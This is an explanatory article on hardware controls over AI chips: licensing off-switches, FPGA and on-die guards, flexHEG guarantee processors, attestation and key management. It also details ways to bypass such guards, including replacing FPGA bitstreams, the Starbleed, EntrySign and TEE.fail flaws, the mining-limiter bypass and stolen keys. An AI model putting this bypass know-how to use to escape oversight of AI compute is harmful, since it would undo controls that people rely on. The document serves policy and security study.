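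For training, Al Ramiah and colleagues would set a threshold on the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. They prefer this to tests of what a model can do, because a test can't reveal a danger that nobody thought to look for. The threshold would need regular revision, since better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computation. It doesn't help with a model already in use that begins to behave dangerously. In that case, someone has to notice the behaviour, judge it serious and act before the harm is done. With daily licences, a cyberattack that takes an hour would be over long before the chips stopped.

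Sharing the decision among several countries is difficult because, with a dead-man's switch, the more signatures a licence requires, the fewer countries it takes to shut down the chips. Suppose three governments each hold a key. If every licence needs all three signatures, any one government can shut down the chips by refusing to sign. If a licence needs only two, two governments must refuse. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an international pause, but Ansari thinks many states would reject a system that let a single authority disable their chips, and he considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones.

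Slowing chips instead of shutting them down reduces the harm from a mistaken decision. An authority that suspects a problem could slow the chips while it investigates, then restore their speed or shut them down. Ma and Forzani designed their limits with several levels for this kind of uncertainty.

### Services that depend on the chip

In both of Petrie's designs, a licence applies to a chip and not to a particular model. Suppose a data centre uses the same chips for a chatbot and for software that checks hospital scans. If the chatbot starts helping people write malicious code, withholding the licences will also stop the scan-checking software. The limits in the Princeton study would probably slow that software too. The six programs that Ma and Forzani used for comparison were not language models, but a neural network that reads scans relies on much the same multiplications as a language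 model.

The authority could warn operators a few days ahead so the hospital could move its software to other chips. But the warning would also give the chatbot's operator time to copy the weights.

An accidental halt could be much larger than a deliberate one. If the authority's signing system broke down, every chip that depended on it would stop when its allowance ran out, in hospitals and banks as well as in AI laboratories. If someone destroyed all copies of the private keys, the chips would never work again. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends encrypted backups in several places and different keys for different batches of chips. Separate keys would also limit the damage if someone stole one.

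Stolen chips raise fewer of these difficulties. The rightful owner reports the theft, the authority stops licensing those chips, and no hospital depends on them. The thief may have copies of a model, but still loses the use of the hardware. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, recommends periodic authorisation because it would make stolen or smuggled chips less useful over time. The paper describes such firmware measures as unlikely to be perfectly secure, and presents them as an addition to export controls that would reduce the number of working smuggled chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that governments and AI developers might choose licensing if the risks of AI development grew serious enough, or when dealing with less trusted buyers.

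## Can a small reprogrammable part govern a fixed accelerator?

Petrie's licences apply to a whole chip, so withholding them stops all of its work, whether that is processing hospital scans or running a chatbot. A narrower rule, such as a limit on training, needs more complicated guard logic, which people would have to revise as AI methods changed. If the guard were reprogrammable, the accelerator beside it could stay fixed and fast.

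A reprogrammable guard takes up little chip area. The off-switch circuit that Ansari describes has about 9,000 logic gates. By Kuon and Rose's ratio, general-purpose FPGA logic needs 35 times the area of fixed logic, so an FPGA version of the circuit would take up as much area as 315,000 ordinary gates. At four transistors per gate, that is about 1.3 million transistors, or less than 0.002% of the 80 billion on an H100.

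### An FPGA on the circuit board

Many servers have a small programmable chip on the main board that switches on the other chips in the right order. Some designers use an FPGA for this and add a security check. The FPGA keeps its bitstream in its own flash memory and starts before the processors. It holds a processor in reset through one pin, reads the processor's firmware and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the FPGA releases the processor; otherwise, it can copy a good version of the firmware from a reserve and try again. Once the server is running, the FPGA can also block attempts to overwrite protected firmware.

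Lattice, an FPGA maker, sells chips for this job and advertises them as the first on the board to start and the last to stop. Intel has published a similar design around its MAX 10 FPGA. Both companies are describing their own products. The American standards agency NIST, in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (2018), independently recommends the same functions (protecting firmware, detecting corruption and restoring a good copy) but does not call for an FPGA. Outside evidence comes from Cisco's routers, in which an FPGA checked the start-up code and reset the machine if the check failed. In 2019, researchers at Red Balloon Security defeated this mechanism by altering the FPGA's bitstream, which Cisco had stored without protection.

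On an AI server, such an FPGA could keep a GPU from starting or let it start only with approved firmware. The weights and calculations do not pass through the FPGA, so unless the designers gave it other sensors, it could not detect whether the GPU was training a model or running a chatbot.

### A reprogrammable block inside the chip

Chip designers can also include a patch of FPGA logic in a larger fixed-circuit chip. Achronix and Menta, among others, sell designs for these embedded FPGA blocks. In an accelerator, the designers might connect the block to counters that record how many multiplications the chip has done, and to a wire that can pause the chip. A signed bitstream would then set the rule for when to pause. Suppose the first rule counted all multiplications and a later one had to count only those on 16-bit numbers. A new bitstream could make the change only if the designers had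 also connected a signal that shows the number format, because nobody could add that connection after the chip was made.

FPGA logic is several times slower than fixed circuits, so a reprogrammable block guarding the accelerator could not check every operation and would have to rely on counters and samples. No maker of leading AI accelerators appears to have announced such a guard.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes putting a security module with updatable firmware on the accelerator. The module would block the chip from running unless the chip's firmware was genuine and current and any required licence was valid. Chips from Apple, AMD, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the necessary features, according to the report. Like the FPGA on the board, the module would mainly control whether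 the chip runs and with which firmware.

### What the guarantee processor can read and block

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would extend the guard's control to the work itself. David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, came up with the original idea. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a small guarantee processor with updatable firmware sits between the accelerator and the rest of the world, and a tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds both.

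An FPGA could do some or all of the guarantee processor's work. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see three advantages in this. Outsiders could audit the published configuration, and the regular pattern of an FPGA's silicon might make a secret alteration easier to find. Engineers could also vary the configuration without changing what it does, which would make many kinds of hidden malicious circuit impractical. They list five kinds of data that the guarantee processor could use:

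| Data | What they can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator's memory | Weights and intermediate results | Other components on the route could falsify the reading |
| Instructions sent to the accelerator | Which calculations the owner ordered | The accelerator must actually carry them out |
| Network traffic | How chips share a job | Work inside one chip stays hidden |
| Performance counters | Number of operations, use of memory and links | The accelerator supplies the figures |
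| Power use | Rough type of work | Different jobs can draw similar power |

The network data are more reliable if the guarantee processor is on the only path into the accelerator, so that every program and all outside data must pass through it. Petrie and Aarne call this position an interlock. In the 2024 version of the proposal, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), the accelerator executes only instructions that the guarantee processor has marked as permitted. When a job reaches a limit, the guarantee processor leaves the next instruction unmarked, and the job stops without damage to the chip.

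The guarantee processor can also control which chips work together. The operator first declares which accelerators will exchange data. Each guarantee processor then generates a random session key and encrypts a copy for each approved recipient, using that recipient's public key. It uses the session key to encrypt everything its accelerator sends, so no other chip can read the data. By withholding session keys, the guarantee processors could keep a cluster below a set size without examining what it computes.

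An interlock close to the accelerator has to be very fast. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring GPUs and 128 with the rest of the server. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic between GPUs would take computation equal to about 3% of the H100's capacity, and encrypting all the memory traffic would take about 11%.

### The enclosure

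Without an enclosure, an owner could disconnect the guarantee processor and wire the accelerator to something else. One type of enclosure has a fine conducting track in its walls and constantly measures the track's resistance, which changes if a drill cuts the track. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off.

When the sensors detect a break-in, the enclosure erases the secret keys inside. It may also destroy the accelerator, for instance by discharging capacitors into it. A chip designed for the purpose could have thousands of antifuses spread through its circuits, and the enclosure would trigger them all at once. Petrie and colleagues would keep this system entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could set it off with a remote command.

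IBM and Private Machines already sell sealed encryption devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such equipment. A GPU is harder to seal because it gives off much more heat, up to 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200, and because parts fail. Meta's training run for a Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s stopped 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected stops to hardware faults. Technicians would have to repair such faults without creating an opportunity for tampering.

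In 2024, Petrie and colleagues thought it was unclear whether a state could break into the best enclosures. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought a state probably could, though they could not estimate the cost per chip.

### Whose consent a new rule needs

The guarantee processor installs new firmware only if enough approved parties have signed it. Suppose five governments hold keys and three must sign. The processor ignores duplicate signatures and unknown signers, and installs the firmware once it counts three valid signatures. This means that a single government, or a thief with one stolen key, cannot change the rules.

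The number of signatures required can vary with the type of change. Replacing the whole firmware might take four, and adjusting a value within a set range might take two. An update can also change who may sign later updates, so a group with enough signatures could shut the others out permanently. Petrie and colleagues do not specify who the parties should be, and say that anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could hold the power to set rules.

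An owner could avoid a new rule by never installing it. To prevent this, firmware could expire after about three months, and the guarantee processor could then block the accelerator until the owner installed a current version. This would also let the signatories shut down every chip, if enough of them refused to sign new firmware and let the existing firmware expire.

Petrie and colleagues suggest letting chips whose firmware has expired fall back on a simple, permanent set of rules, such as a limit on how many chips can work together. This would protect owners if the signatories deadlocked or kept making the rules harsher. But Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that nobody could fix a security flaw in the permanent version without the owners' cooperation. An owner who knew of one could let the firmware expire and then exploit the flaw.

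### How an outsider can check the rules

An outsider can confirm a guarantee processor's firmware by remote attestation, which takes five steps:

1. During manufacture, the guarantee processor receives a private key that never leaves it, and the maker signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. At each start, unalterable code calculates the fingerprint of the firmware and stores it where the firmware cannot change it.
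3. The outsider sends a nonce, so that an old report will not pass.
4. The guarantee processor signs the nonce and the fingerprint together, and returns them with its certificate.
5. The outsider checks both signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved firmware.

If the firmware's source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, the outsider can compile it and calculate the expected fingerprint independently. On an FPGA, the fingerprint can also cover the bitstream, and researchers have built prototypes that report this fingerprint.

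An attestation identifies the rules but does not show that they work, so it would not reveal a flaw in the approved firmware. Anyone who extracted the private key could sign false reports. An inspector also cannot request a report from a chip that the owner has hidden.

Nvidia's GPUs already support attestation in their confidential mode. As of 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, this mode did not yet cover jobs spread over several servers. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia announced in January 2026, encrypts every link among its 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. But attackers have got past comparable protections. Semiconductor Engineering's *Confidential Computing To Secure AI Workloads* mentions two such attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) doubts that the security assumptions are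 acceptable for policing AI. A purely mathematical proof of what a computer did would need no special hardware. For AI, such proofs still require far too much computation, according to *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

### Four ways to add a guard

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of modifying accelerators, from changes in software to new silicon:

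| Option | What changes | Time to deployment | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Programs on the server's ordinary processors record the work | Soonest | Can prove what ran, but cannot stop the owner from running something else |
| Firmware | Makers reprogram processors already on the GPU or network card | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Harder to bypass than software, but limited by the chip's existing protections |
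| Retrofitted hardware | A new part plugs into the server or replaces the network card | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Easier to separate from the accelerator than a built-in guard |
| Integrated hardware | Makers put the guard on the accelerator's board or die | 3.7–7.9 years | Best protection and access to data |

The last estimate is that changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the most advanced AI. If manufacturers started in October 2026, both stages would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped flexHEG would be ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies planned to build before 2030.

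For a project without the chipmakers' help, Petrie and Aarne favour putting the guard on the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Amazon already uses its own network cards, called Nitro, as a security barrier between customers. Petrie and Aarne think a programme costing $10 million to $100 million could produce a working system with a guard on the network card and an enclosure that reveals tampering.

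A full flexHEG system on a leading accelerator, with an interlock and automatic checks of complex rules, is still a proposal. In 2024 a team was building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. Petrie and colleagues did not expect this prototype to meet all their security requirements. By 2025 a prototype monitored an accelerator's power use.

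### A rule that limits training but permits inference

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations but leaves inference, the use of a finished model, unrestricted. The guard has to distinguish training from inference, and the clearest difference is that training changes the weights. If the two-input neuron from the first section has weights 0.7 and −0.5, a training step might change them to 0.69 and −0.48, while inference only reads them.

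When many chips train a model together, they usually exchange corrections to its weights at every step. For a model with 8 billion weights and 2 bytes per correction, that is 16 gigabytes per step. A chatbot sends much less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) puts the packaging around each token of a streamed answer at about 200 bytes, so 10,000 tokens per second come to roughly 2 megabytes per second.

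A guard could therefore limit each server's outside connection to 100 megabytes per second. The chatbot would have 50 times the capacity it needed. Each exchange of corrections during training would take 160 seconds, so a run with a million steps would need five years for communication. But the limit would also slow a weather simulation that shares data between servers, and it would not slow training that fits on one server, such as training an adapter that removes a model's safeguards.

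Petrie and Aarne propose counting operations instead. Each interlock keeps a list of the chips whose work could have influenced the data it holds, with an operation count for each chip, and attaches the list to everything it sends. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which does 1,000 and sends its result back. If the chips kept only a single total, B would send back a count of 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again to get 5,000. With separate entries, A's list shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A list of a million chips would take only about 30 megabytes.

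A developer might try to reset the count by saving a partly trained model and loading it later as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would require an auditor to approve large amounts of outside data, or make the developer wait about three months before using them. Ten runs of 10²⁶ operations each would then have nine waits between them, or 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and give 30 months.)

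The count could still stop legitimate inference. Suppose a model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and that count is stored with its weights, leaving 10²⁵ operations before the limit. A server with eight H100s, each doing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would take about 40 years to use them up. But if 16,000 such chips exchanged data while serving users, their combined count would reach the limit in about a week, even though they had done no training. To avoid this, the guard would have to exempt inference, so it would again need a way to recognise inference.

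The developer could declare each operation, and the guarantee processor could repeat a random sample to check the declarations. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to have about as much computing power as one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell GPU, which would let it repeat roughly one operation in 192. If a developer lied about 1,000 operations, the chance that every lie would go undetected would be (191/192)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.5%. This assumes that the developer cannot predict the sample or falsify what the guarantee processor reads from memory.

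Even with an accurate list of operations, the guard could misclassify some jobs. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, a program scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the weights. The machines that generate the answers are doing ordinary inference, though their output is used for training. A developer who did not mind being caught could also keep altering a forbidden job until the guard accepted it. If the guard stopped a permitted job by mistake, the developer might have to reveal trade secrets to prove it.

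Dalrymple's original idea was that chips would enforce the rules automatically, without reporting anything to an authority. By 2025, he and his co-authors thought this probably wouldn't be feasible, at least in early versions. They pointed out that a chip cannot detect malicious intent. A program that searches for security holes does much the same calculations whether its user wants to repair or exploit them.

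### Removing or bypassing the guard

A guard on the circuit board is usually easier to remove than one on the accelerator's die. If an FPGA holds a GPU in reset through one wire, a technician may be able to cut the wire and connect the GPU's pin to the voltage that lets it run. Thieves could also divert GPUs before anyone adds the guards. The GPU's designers could prevent both by pairing the chips, so that the GPU works only after its own guarantee processor proves its identity with a secret key. Pairing requires changing the GPU itself, or at least its firmware.

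A guard on the die is made with the same masks as the accelerator, so every chip has one. Disabling it would probably require laboratory equipment such as a focused ion beam. But a guard inside a secret commercial design would be harder for outsiders to inspect than a separate chip with published plans. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the guard in its own block on the die and publishing that block's design.

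An owner may be able to evade the guard without tampering with it. A network card handles traffic between racks, but the 72 Blackwell GPUs inside an NVL72 rack communicate over separate links. Training Llama 3.1 8B took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations. One NVL72 rack, running at 40% of its rated speed of 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, could do that in about four months without sending any corrections through the network card. To detect the training, the card would have to read the GPUs' memory, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might falsify those readings.

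Rival governments might not trust the guard chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, which found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Their own design does not need a chip that both sides trust. Devices on the cables at the edge of a data centre record fingerprints of everything that enters or leaves. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of each message sent to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that it contains only fingerprints. The inspectors can later demand the original data and have a separate, secure facility rerun the work to see whether it matches. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also avoids mutually trusted chips and relies on guards and inspections at the building.

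Cankaya and colleagues have specified their device but not built it. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. The device could expose a forbidden training run afterwards, but an operator willing to break the agreement openly could continue training.

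## Can the control be undone or turned against its users?

Suppose an AI server has an FPGA on its main board that keeps the GPU in reset until a valid licence arrives, and the server's owner wants to run the GPU without one. The main argument against such a guard has five steps:

1. An FPGA forms whatever circuit its latest bitstream describes.
2. The owner of an FPGA can usually load any bitstream they like.
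3. The owner can therefore replace the guard with a circuit that always lets the GPU run.
4. A key fused into the FPGA can prevent this, because the chip then rejects files without the right signature.
5. However, the owner may be able to buy the same model of FPGA without a fused key and solder it in place of the original.

### Who can rewrite the guard

An FPGA runs whatever circuit is loaded onto it, regardless of the circuit's purpose, so an owner can replace a guard built from lookup tables as easily as any other design. The replacement can be much simpler than the original, because it only has to send the signal that releases the GPU, without checking licences or counting operations. Encrypting the guard's bitstream would therefore give little protection, since it would hide how the guard works, and the owner only needs to know which pin releases the GPU.

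Whether the owner can load a bitstream depends on which of the FPGA's optional protections the server's manufacturer turned on before the sale. After researchers announced a serious flaw in FPGA encryption in 2020, National Instruments, which makes measuring equipment, reviewed its products and reported in *Starbleed* that none of them used the flawed feature. Leaving the protections off is reasonable if customers are meant to program the FPGA themselves, but it would make a guard useless against its owner.

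Sometimes the guard has to restrain a customer who rents the GPU over the internet, rather than the GPU's owner. That customer can't connect a cable to the board, so even an unlocked FPGA could limit what they do, provided the cloud company cooperated and kept intruders out of its management network.

The owner can get past a fused key only with the matching private key, a flaw in the circuit that checks signatures, or a different chip. Distributors sell FPGAs with unblown fuses so that each buyer can choose a key, and a well-equipped repair workshop can replace the FPGA on a board. Pairing the GPU with its original FPGA would stop a replacement from working, but would require the GPU maker's help.

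Pairing also can't help when the neural network itself runs on the FPGA, because the owner of a restricted FPGA could buy an unrestricted one and run the network on that. To prevent this, a government would have to control sales of blank FPGAs, which makers of phone masts and factory equipment also buy.

The argument therefore holds for an ordinary FPGA but not for one with a fused key and a paired GPU, because the security of that arrangement depends on the fuses, the checking circuit and the GPU, which no bitstream can change.

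### Guards that nobody can rewrite

A guard in the accelerator's own fixed circuits is harder to remove and harder to repair:

| Guard | What the owner needs to get past it | How the authority can repair a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| FPGA that accepts any bitstream | A cable and another bitstream | A new bitstream, if the owner lets it load |
| FPGA with a fused key | The private key, a flaw in the checking circuit or an unrestricted replacement | A signed bitstream, except for flaws in the checking circuit |
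| Firmware on the accelerator | The private key or a flaw in secure boot | Signed firmware, except for flaws in the boot ROM |
| Fixed circuits on the accelerator | Laboratory work on each chip, a stolen key or a flaw in the design | New chips |

Petrie's embedded off-switch belongs in the last row. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes building even the public key into the wiring, because if the factory wrote the key into antifuses later, someone could set it wrongly, by accident or on purpose. Petrie designed the system mainly to withstand a secret project with about $1 billion that is trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Such a project could spend $100,000 on each chip, but it would have to make thousands of precise edits per chip, on circuits too small for most common ion-beam tools. By contrast, once someone has written a bitstream that bypasses an FPGA guard, copying it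 to 10,000 boards costs almost nothing.

Since nobody can repair these circuits after manufacture, Petrie suggests building several kinds of security block into each chip. Some would use different signature schemes, including ones intended to withstand a quantum computer, and some would use no cryptography. A block without cryptography would hold 10,000 secret bits that the authority also knows. To issue each monthly licence, the authority would have to supply the values of 50 bits that the block picks at random.

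Over five years, allowing for restarts, an owner might collect 100 licences and learn up to 5,000 of the bits. The owner would then know about 25 of the next 50 and have to guess the rest. There are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible answers, so trying them all would take about a year with a one-second delay for each attempt.

Using several kinds of block makes the guard harder to bypass but can make the chip less reliable, because the chip runs only if every kind accepts the licence. Suppose a chip has three kinds, and each has a 5% chance of a flaw that lets attackers through and a 5% chance of a flaw that rejects valid licences. The chance that attackers can get past all three is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. The chance that at least one kind wrongly stops the chip is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Testing should catch many such faults before the chips go on sale, but might miss one that appears only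 after a year's use.

Someone involved in design or manufacture could also add a secret way to bypass the guard or trigger it. Petrie recommends taking apart a sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits. If 1% of the chips had an alteration, a random sample of 300 would miss it about 5% of the time. If only one chip in a thousand had it, such as those for a particular customer, a sample of that size would miss it 74% of the time.

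### Starbleed

In April 2020, German researchers announced Starbleed, a flaw in FPGAs from Xilinx, now part of AMD. It affects the 7-Series, which Xilinx was still selling widely, and the older Virtex-6. Both have circuits that decrypt a bitstream and check that nobody has altered it. *The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar) showed that an attacker could defeat both protections to read a company's secret design, change it, and load the altered version as if it were genuine.

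The attack requires the encrypted bitstream and access to a port used to configure the FPGA, but no sophisticated tools. Ender and colleagues thought that an attacker might reach the port remotely on some systems. According to All About Circuits, Xilinx replied that researchers had proved the attack only with close physical access, and advised customers to protect their products against tampering. A need for physical access would partly reassure a factory worried about hackers abroad, but not a regulator, because an owner who wants to remove a guard already has that access.

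The trade magazine Electronic Design thought the general press had exaggerated the danger, because the flaw matters only in systems that depend on the encryption. A guard that had to resist its owner would depend on that encryption.

Xilinx confirmed that no software update could fix Starbleed. An FPGA needs its decryption and checking circuits before it has loaded any design, so the factory must build them into the silicon. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Critical “Starbleed” vulnerability in FPGA chips identified* (2020) quotes Paar's conclusion that only replacing the chip can remove the vulnerability. An engineer could load a new neural network or guard onto an affected FPGA in less than a second, but could not repair the circuit that controls which files the chip accepts.

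The researchers suggested adding a circuit to the board that would reset the FPGA and erase its key if it detected an attack. That would make an attack harder for an outsider, but an owner could alter the board.

Designers can reduce the part of the protection that nobody can repair. In a prototype on another Xilinx chip, the fixed circuit only checks the signature on a small starter bitstream. This bitstream contains a circuit that decrypts the main design and loads it by partial reconfiguration. Engineers can fix a flaw in the decryption circuit by issuing a new starter bitstream, but a flaw in the fixed signature check would still be permanent.

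### Newer FPGAs

Xilinx redesigned the encryption for its next generations, UltraScale and UltraScale+, and the Starbleed team could not make the attack work on them. But *JustSTART* (Ender, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) describes a different flaw in these chips, which lets an attacker bypass the signature check. AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024) confirms that an FPGA that checks signatures but does not require encryption can load any bitstream without reporting an error.

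This flaw is also in the fixed circuits, but the chips already had a setting that blocks the attack. AMD tells customers to blow a fuse that makes the FPGA accept only encrypted bitstreams. A company can blow the fuse at any time on equipment in its own building. If the FPGA is guarding someone else's server, the company needs to do it before delivery, because an owner who wants to remove the guard will not cooperate afterwards.

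Four months later, AMD reported in *Design Advisory for UltraScale 3D ICs and UltraScale+ 3D ICs* (2024) that Vivado, its software for designing FPGA circuits, sometimes mistakenly accepted unsafe encryption settings. This affected UltraScale and UltraScale+ FPGAs made of several pieces of silicon in one package. An attacker with a bitstream made with those settings could forge others for every device with the same key. A company that had already sent out such a bitstream would have to change the key on all those devices, which was possible if the key was in battery-powered memory but not if it was in fuses.

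### The flaw in AMD's microcode check

In February 2025, AMD disclosed a flaw in how its server processors check the signature on new microcode. The flaw, called EntrySign, had let Google researchers load microcode that AMD had not signed. It affects five generations of processors, Zen 1 to Zen 5. AMD added Zen 5 to its list in April. According to *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), a notice from the server maker MiTAC, the researchers could forge a signature for any microcode they chose. AMD had received no reports of attacks on real systems.

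An attacker needs administrator rights on the server. AMD warned in particular about its confidential mode, which is meant to keep even administrators out. The requirement does not protect a guard from the server's owner, who normally has administrator rights.

Unlike Starbleed, this flaw can be fixed with an update, but the fix has to be applied early, while the server's BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, is running. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), a guide from the makers of a widely used version of Linux, warns that updating the operating system is not enough and that a server also needs a new BIOS from its manufacturer. Without it, the processor can't verify the new signature format, and the most recent microcode it can load is from October 2025. The server would miss any later fixes that AMD issued in the new format.

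AMD's repair helps owners who want it, but an owner who wanted to load unsigned microcode could decline to update the BIOS. If the server was in confidential mode, a customer could check the processor's signed attestation report to see whether the repair was in place. If it was missing, the customer could refuse to send data but could not make the owner install the repair.

### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

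In early 2021, Ethereum cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to get them. Nvidia designed its RTX 3060 card to detect Ethereum mining and slow it down while running games at full speed. A limiter on AI training would also need to detect one kind of calculation and leave others unaffected. Nvidia claimed that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's BIOS protected the limiter, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*.

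Nvidia itself undid the limiter within weeks. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reports that the company published a driver for software developers that lacked part of the limiter's code. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already downloaded and shared it, and anyone with the card could install it like any other driver. A signature check would not have helped, because the driver came from Nvidia.

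Nvidia added revised limiters to most cards in the same series. Miners found ways to recover part of the lost speed, and in May 2022 the mining software company NiceHash announced that it had recovered all of it. TechSpot's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance* reports that several outlets tested the software and confirmed this. Nvidia had put a third version of the limiter on two cards released that year. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reports that NiceHash got past about 90% of that limit within weeks of the May announcement.

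NiceHash needed only the access to the chips that an ordinary owner has. Nvidia could have fixed the limiter in a new driver or new firmware, but miners had a financial reason to keep the old version.

The revised limiters still held back many miners for about a year, and Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022. A limiter that lasts a year can therefore be useful if the problem is temporary. Limits on AI training would probably have to last much longer, and the companies and governments trying to get past them would have far more money than most miners.

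### Attestation on current servers

Remote attestation depends on the owner being unable to extract the private key that signs the attestation reports. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on current Intel and AMD server processors. With physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted these signing keys. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys also compromise the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs. An operator could run an AI job without the GPU's protections and still send the customer a report showing that the protections were on.

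The researchers took the keys from the servers' ordinary processors. Better protection for the GPU alone might therefore not be enough if its attestation depends on the processor beside it.

Intel (2025) replied that its protections are still not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. The companies' position is defensible if the customer trusts the data centre's staff and mainly fears hackers. But O'Gara and colleagues point out that when chips enforce rules on their owners, the owners may be the attackers.

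O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three kinds of opponent, following Aarne, Fist and Withers. Some spend little and are very afraid of discovery. Others spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and the most dangerous spend heavily and don't care if they are discovered. All three could afford an attack that costs $1,000. Surprise inspections and tamper-evident seals might deter those who fear discovery, but an openly hostile government would refuse to admit the inspectors.

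### Stolen and lost keys

Even a control that resists tampering by the chip's owner can do harm if the wrong person has the key, and how much harm depends on what the key signs. Someone who stole the licence key for Petrie's off-switch could unlock chips but couldn't stop them, because a chip stops only when no licences arrive. Someone who stole the key for a guard's firmware or bitstream could do both. They could also load a guard that never let the accelerator run and accepted further updates only from them.

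In 2022, the hacker group Lapsus$ stole and published two keys that the chipmaker Nvidia had used to sign Windows software. Other criminals then used the keys to make malware look as if it came from Nvidia. The certificates for both keys had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them.

To prevent key theft, Petrie recommends using hardware security modules, sealed devices that sign files without revealing the key, and requiring several independent parties to sign together. He also recommends backing up keys in case one is lost, but the backups would give thieves more targets.

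Suppose that each place where a party keeps a key or a copy has a 1% chance per year of a theft and a 1% chance of a loss, for example in a fire, and that these events are independent. The risks are then:

| Arrangement | Thieves can sign, chance per year | Nobody can sign, chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| One key, one copy | 1% | 1% |
| One key, three copies | 3% | 0.0001% |
| Three keys, all must sign | 0.0001% | 3% |
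| Three keys, any two must sign | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Five keys, any three must sign | 0.001% | 0.001% |

Requiring signatures from any three of five parties reduces both risks by a factor of about 1,000, compared with a single key. The reduction could be smaller, because the events may not be independent. If all five parties bought the same model of security module, one flaw in it could expose all five keys.

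Joint signing is also a weak check on routine licences, because each party's computer would have to approve them automatically. It is a better check on a new version of the guard's firmware, since officials could discuss that for weeks. O'Gara and colleagues say more research is needed on how to design a system in which several parties issue licences together.

Petrie's separate keys for different batches of chips would only partly limit the damage from a stolen key. If a million chips were split evenly into 100 batches, a thief with one key could unlock 10,000 chips, enough for the secret project in his main scenario. The damage would also be permanent, because the public key is wired into each chip and nobody can replace it. Each new key would require at least one new photomask, which discourages small batches. And if the authority kept all 100 private keys in the same building, a thief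 might be able to steal them all in one burglary.

### Mistakes, blackmail and abuse

An authority with genuine keys could still shut down many chips by mistake. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed treatment, and staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. A faulty update to a guard could do the same to AI servers. The authority could limit the damage by sending each update to a few chips first, but a fault that took a month to appear might still reach every chip.

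If the system that issues licences develops a fault, a long licence period gives engineers time to repair it, but also makes an emergency shutdown slower. A long licence does not help if a bad update makes the guard reject valid licences or halt the chip immediately.

Someone might also threaten the people who hold the keys. In 2022, Lapsus$ threatened to publish a method for bypassing Nvidia's mining limiter unless the company issued firmware that removed it, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm*. The group claimed to have stolen about a terabyte of Nvidia's data. Forkast reports that it also demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source. Nvidia said it expected no disruption to its business, and there is no sign that it gave in. A company would find it harder to refuse if the blackmailers could stop every AI chip in its customers'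 hospitals.

A government can order a company or official in its territory that holds a signing key to use it, so it does not need to steal the key. Requiring parties in several countries to sign jointly protects against an order in one of them, but not if the governments cooperate or if one of them makes a chipmaker add another key before the chips leave the factory. Governments already accuse one another of hiding controls in chips.

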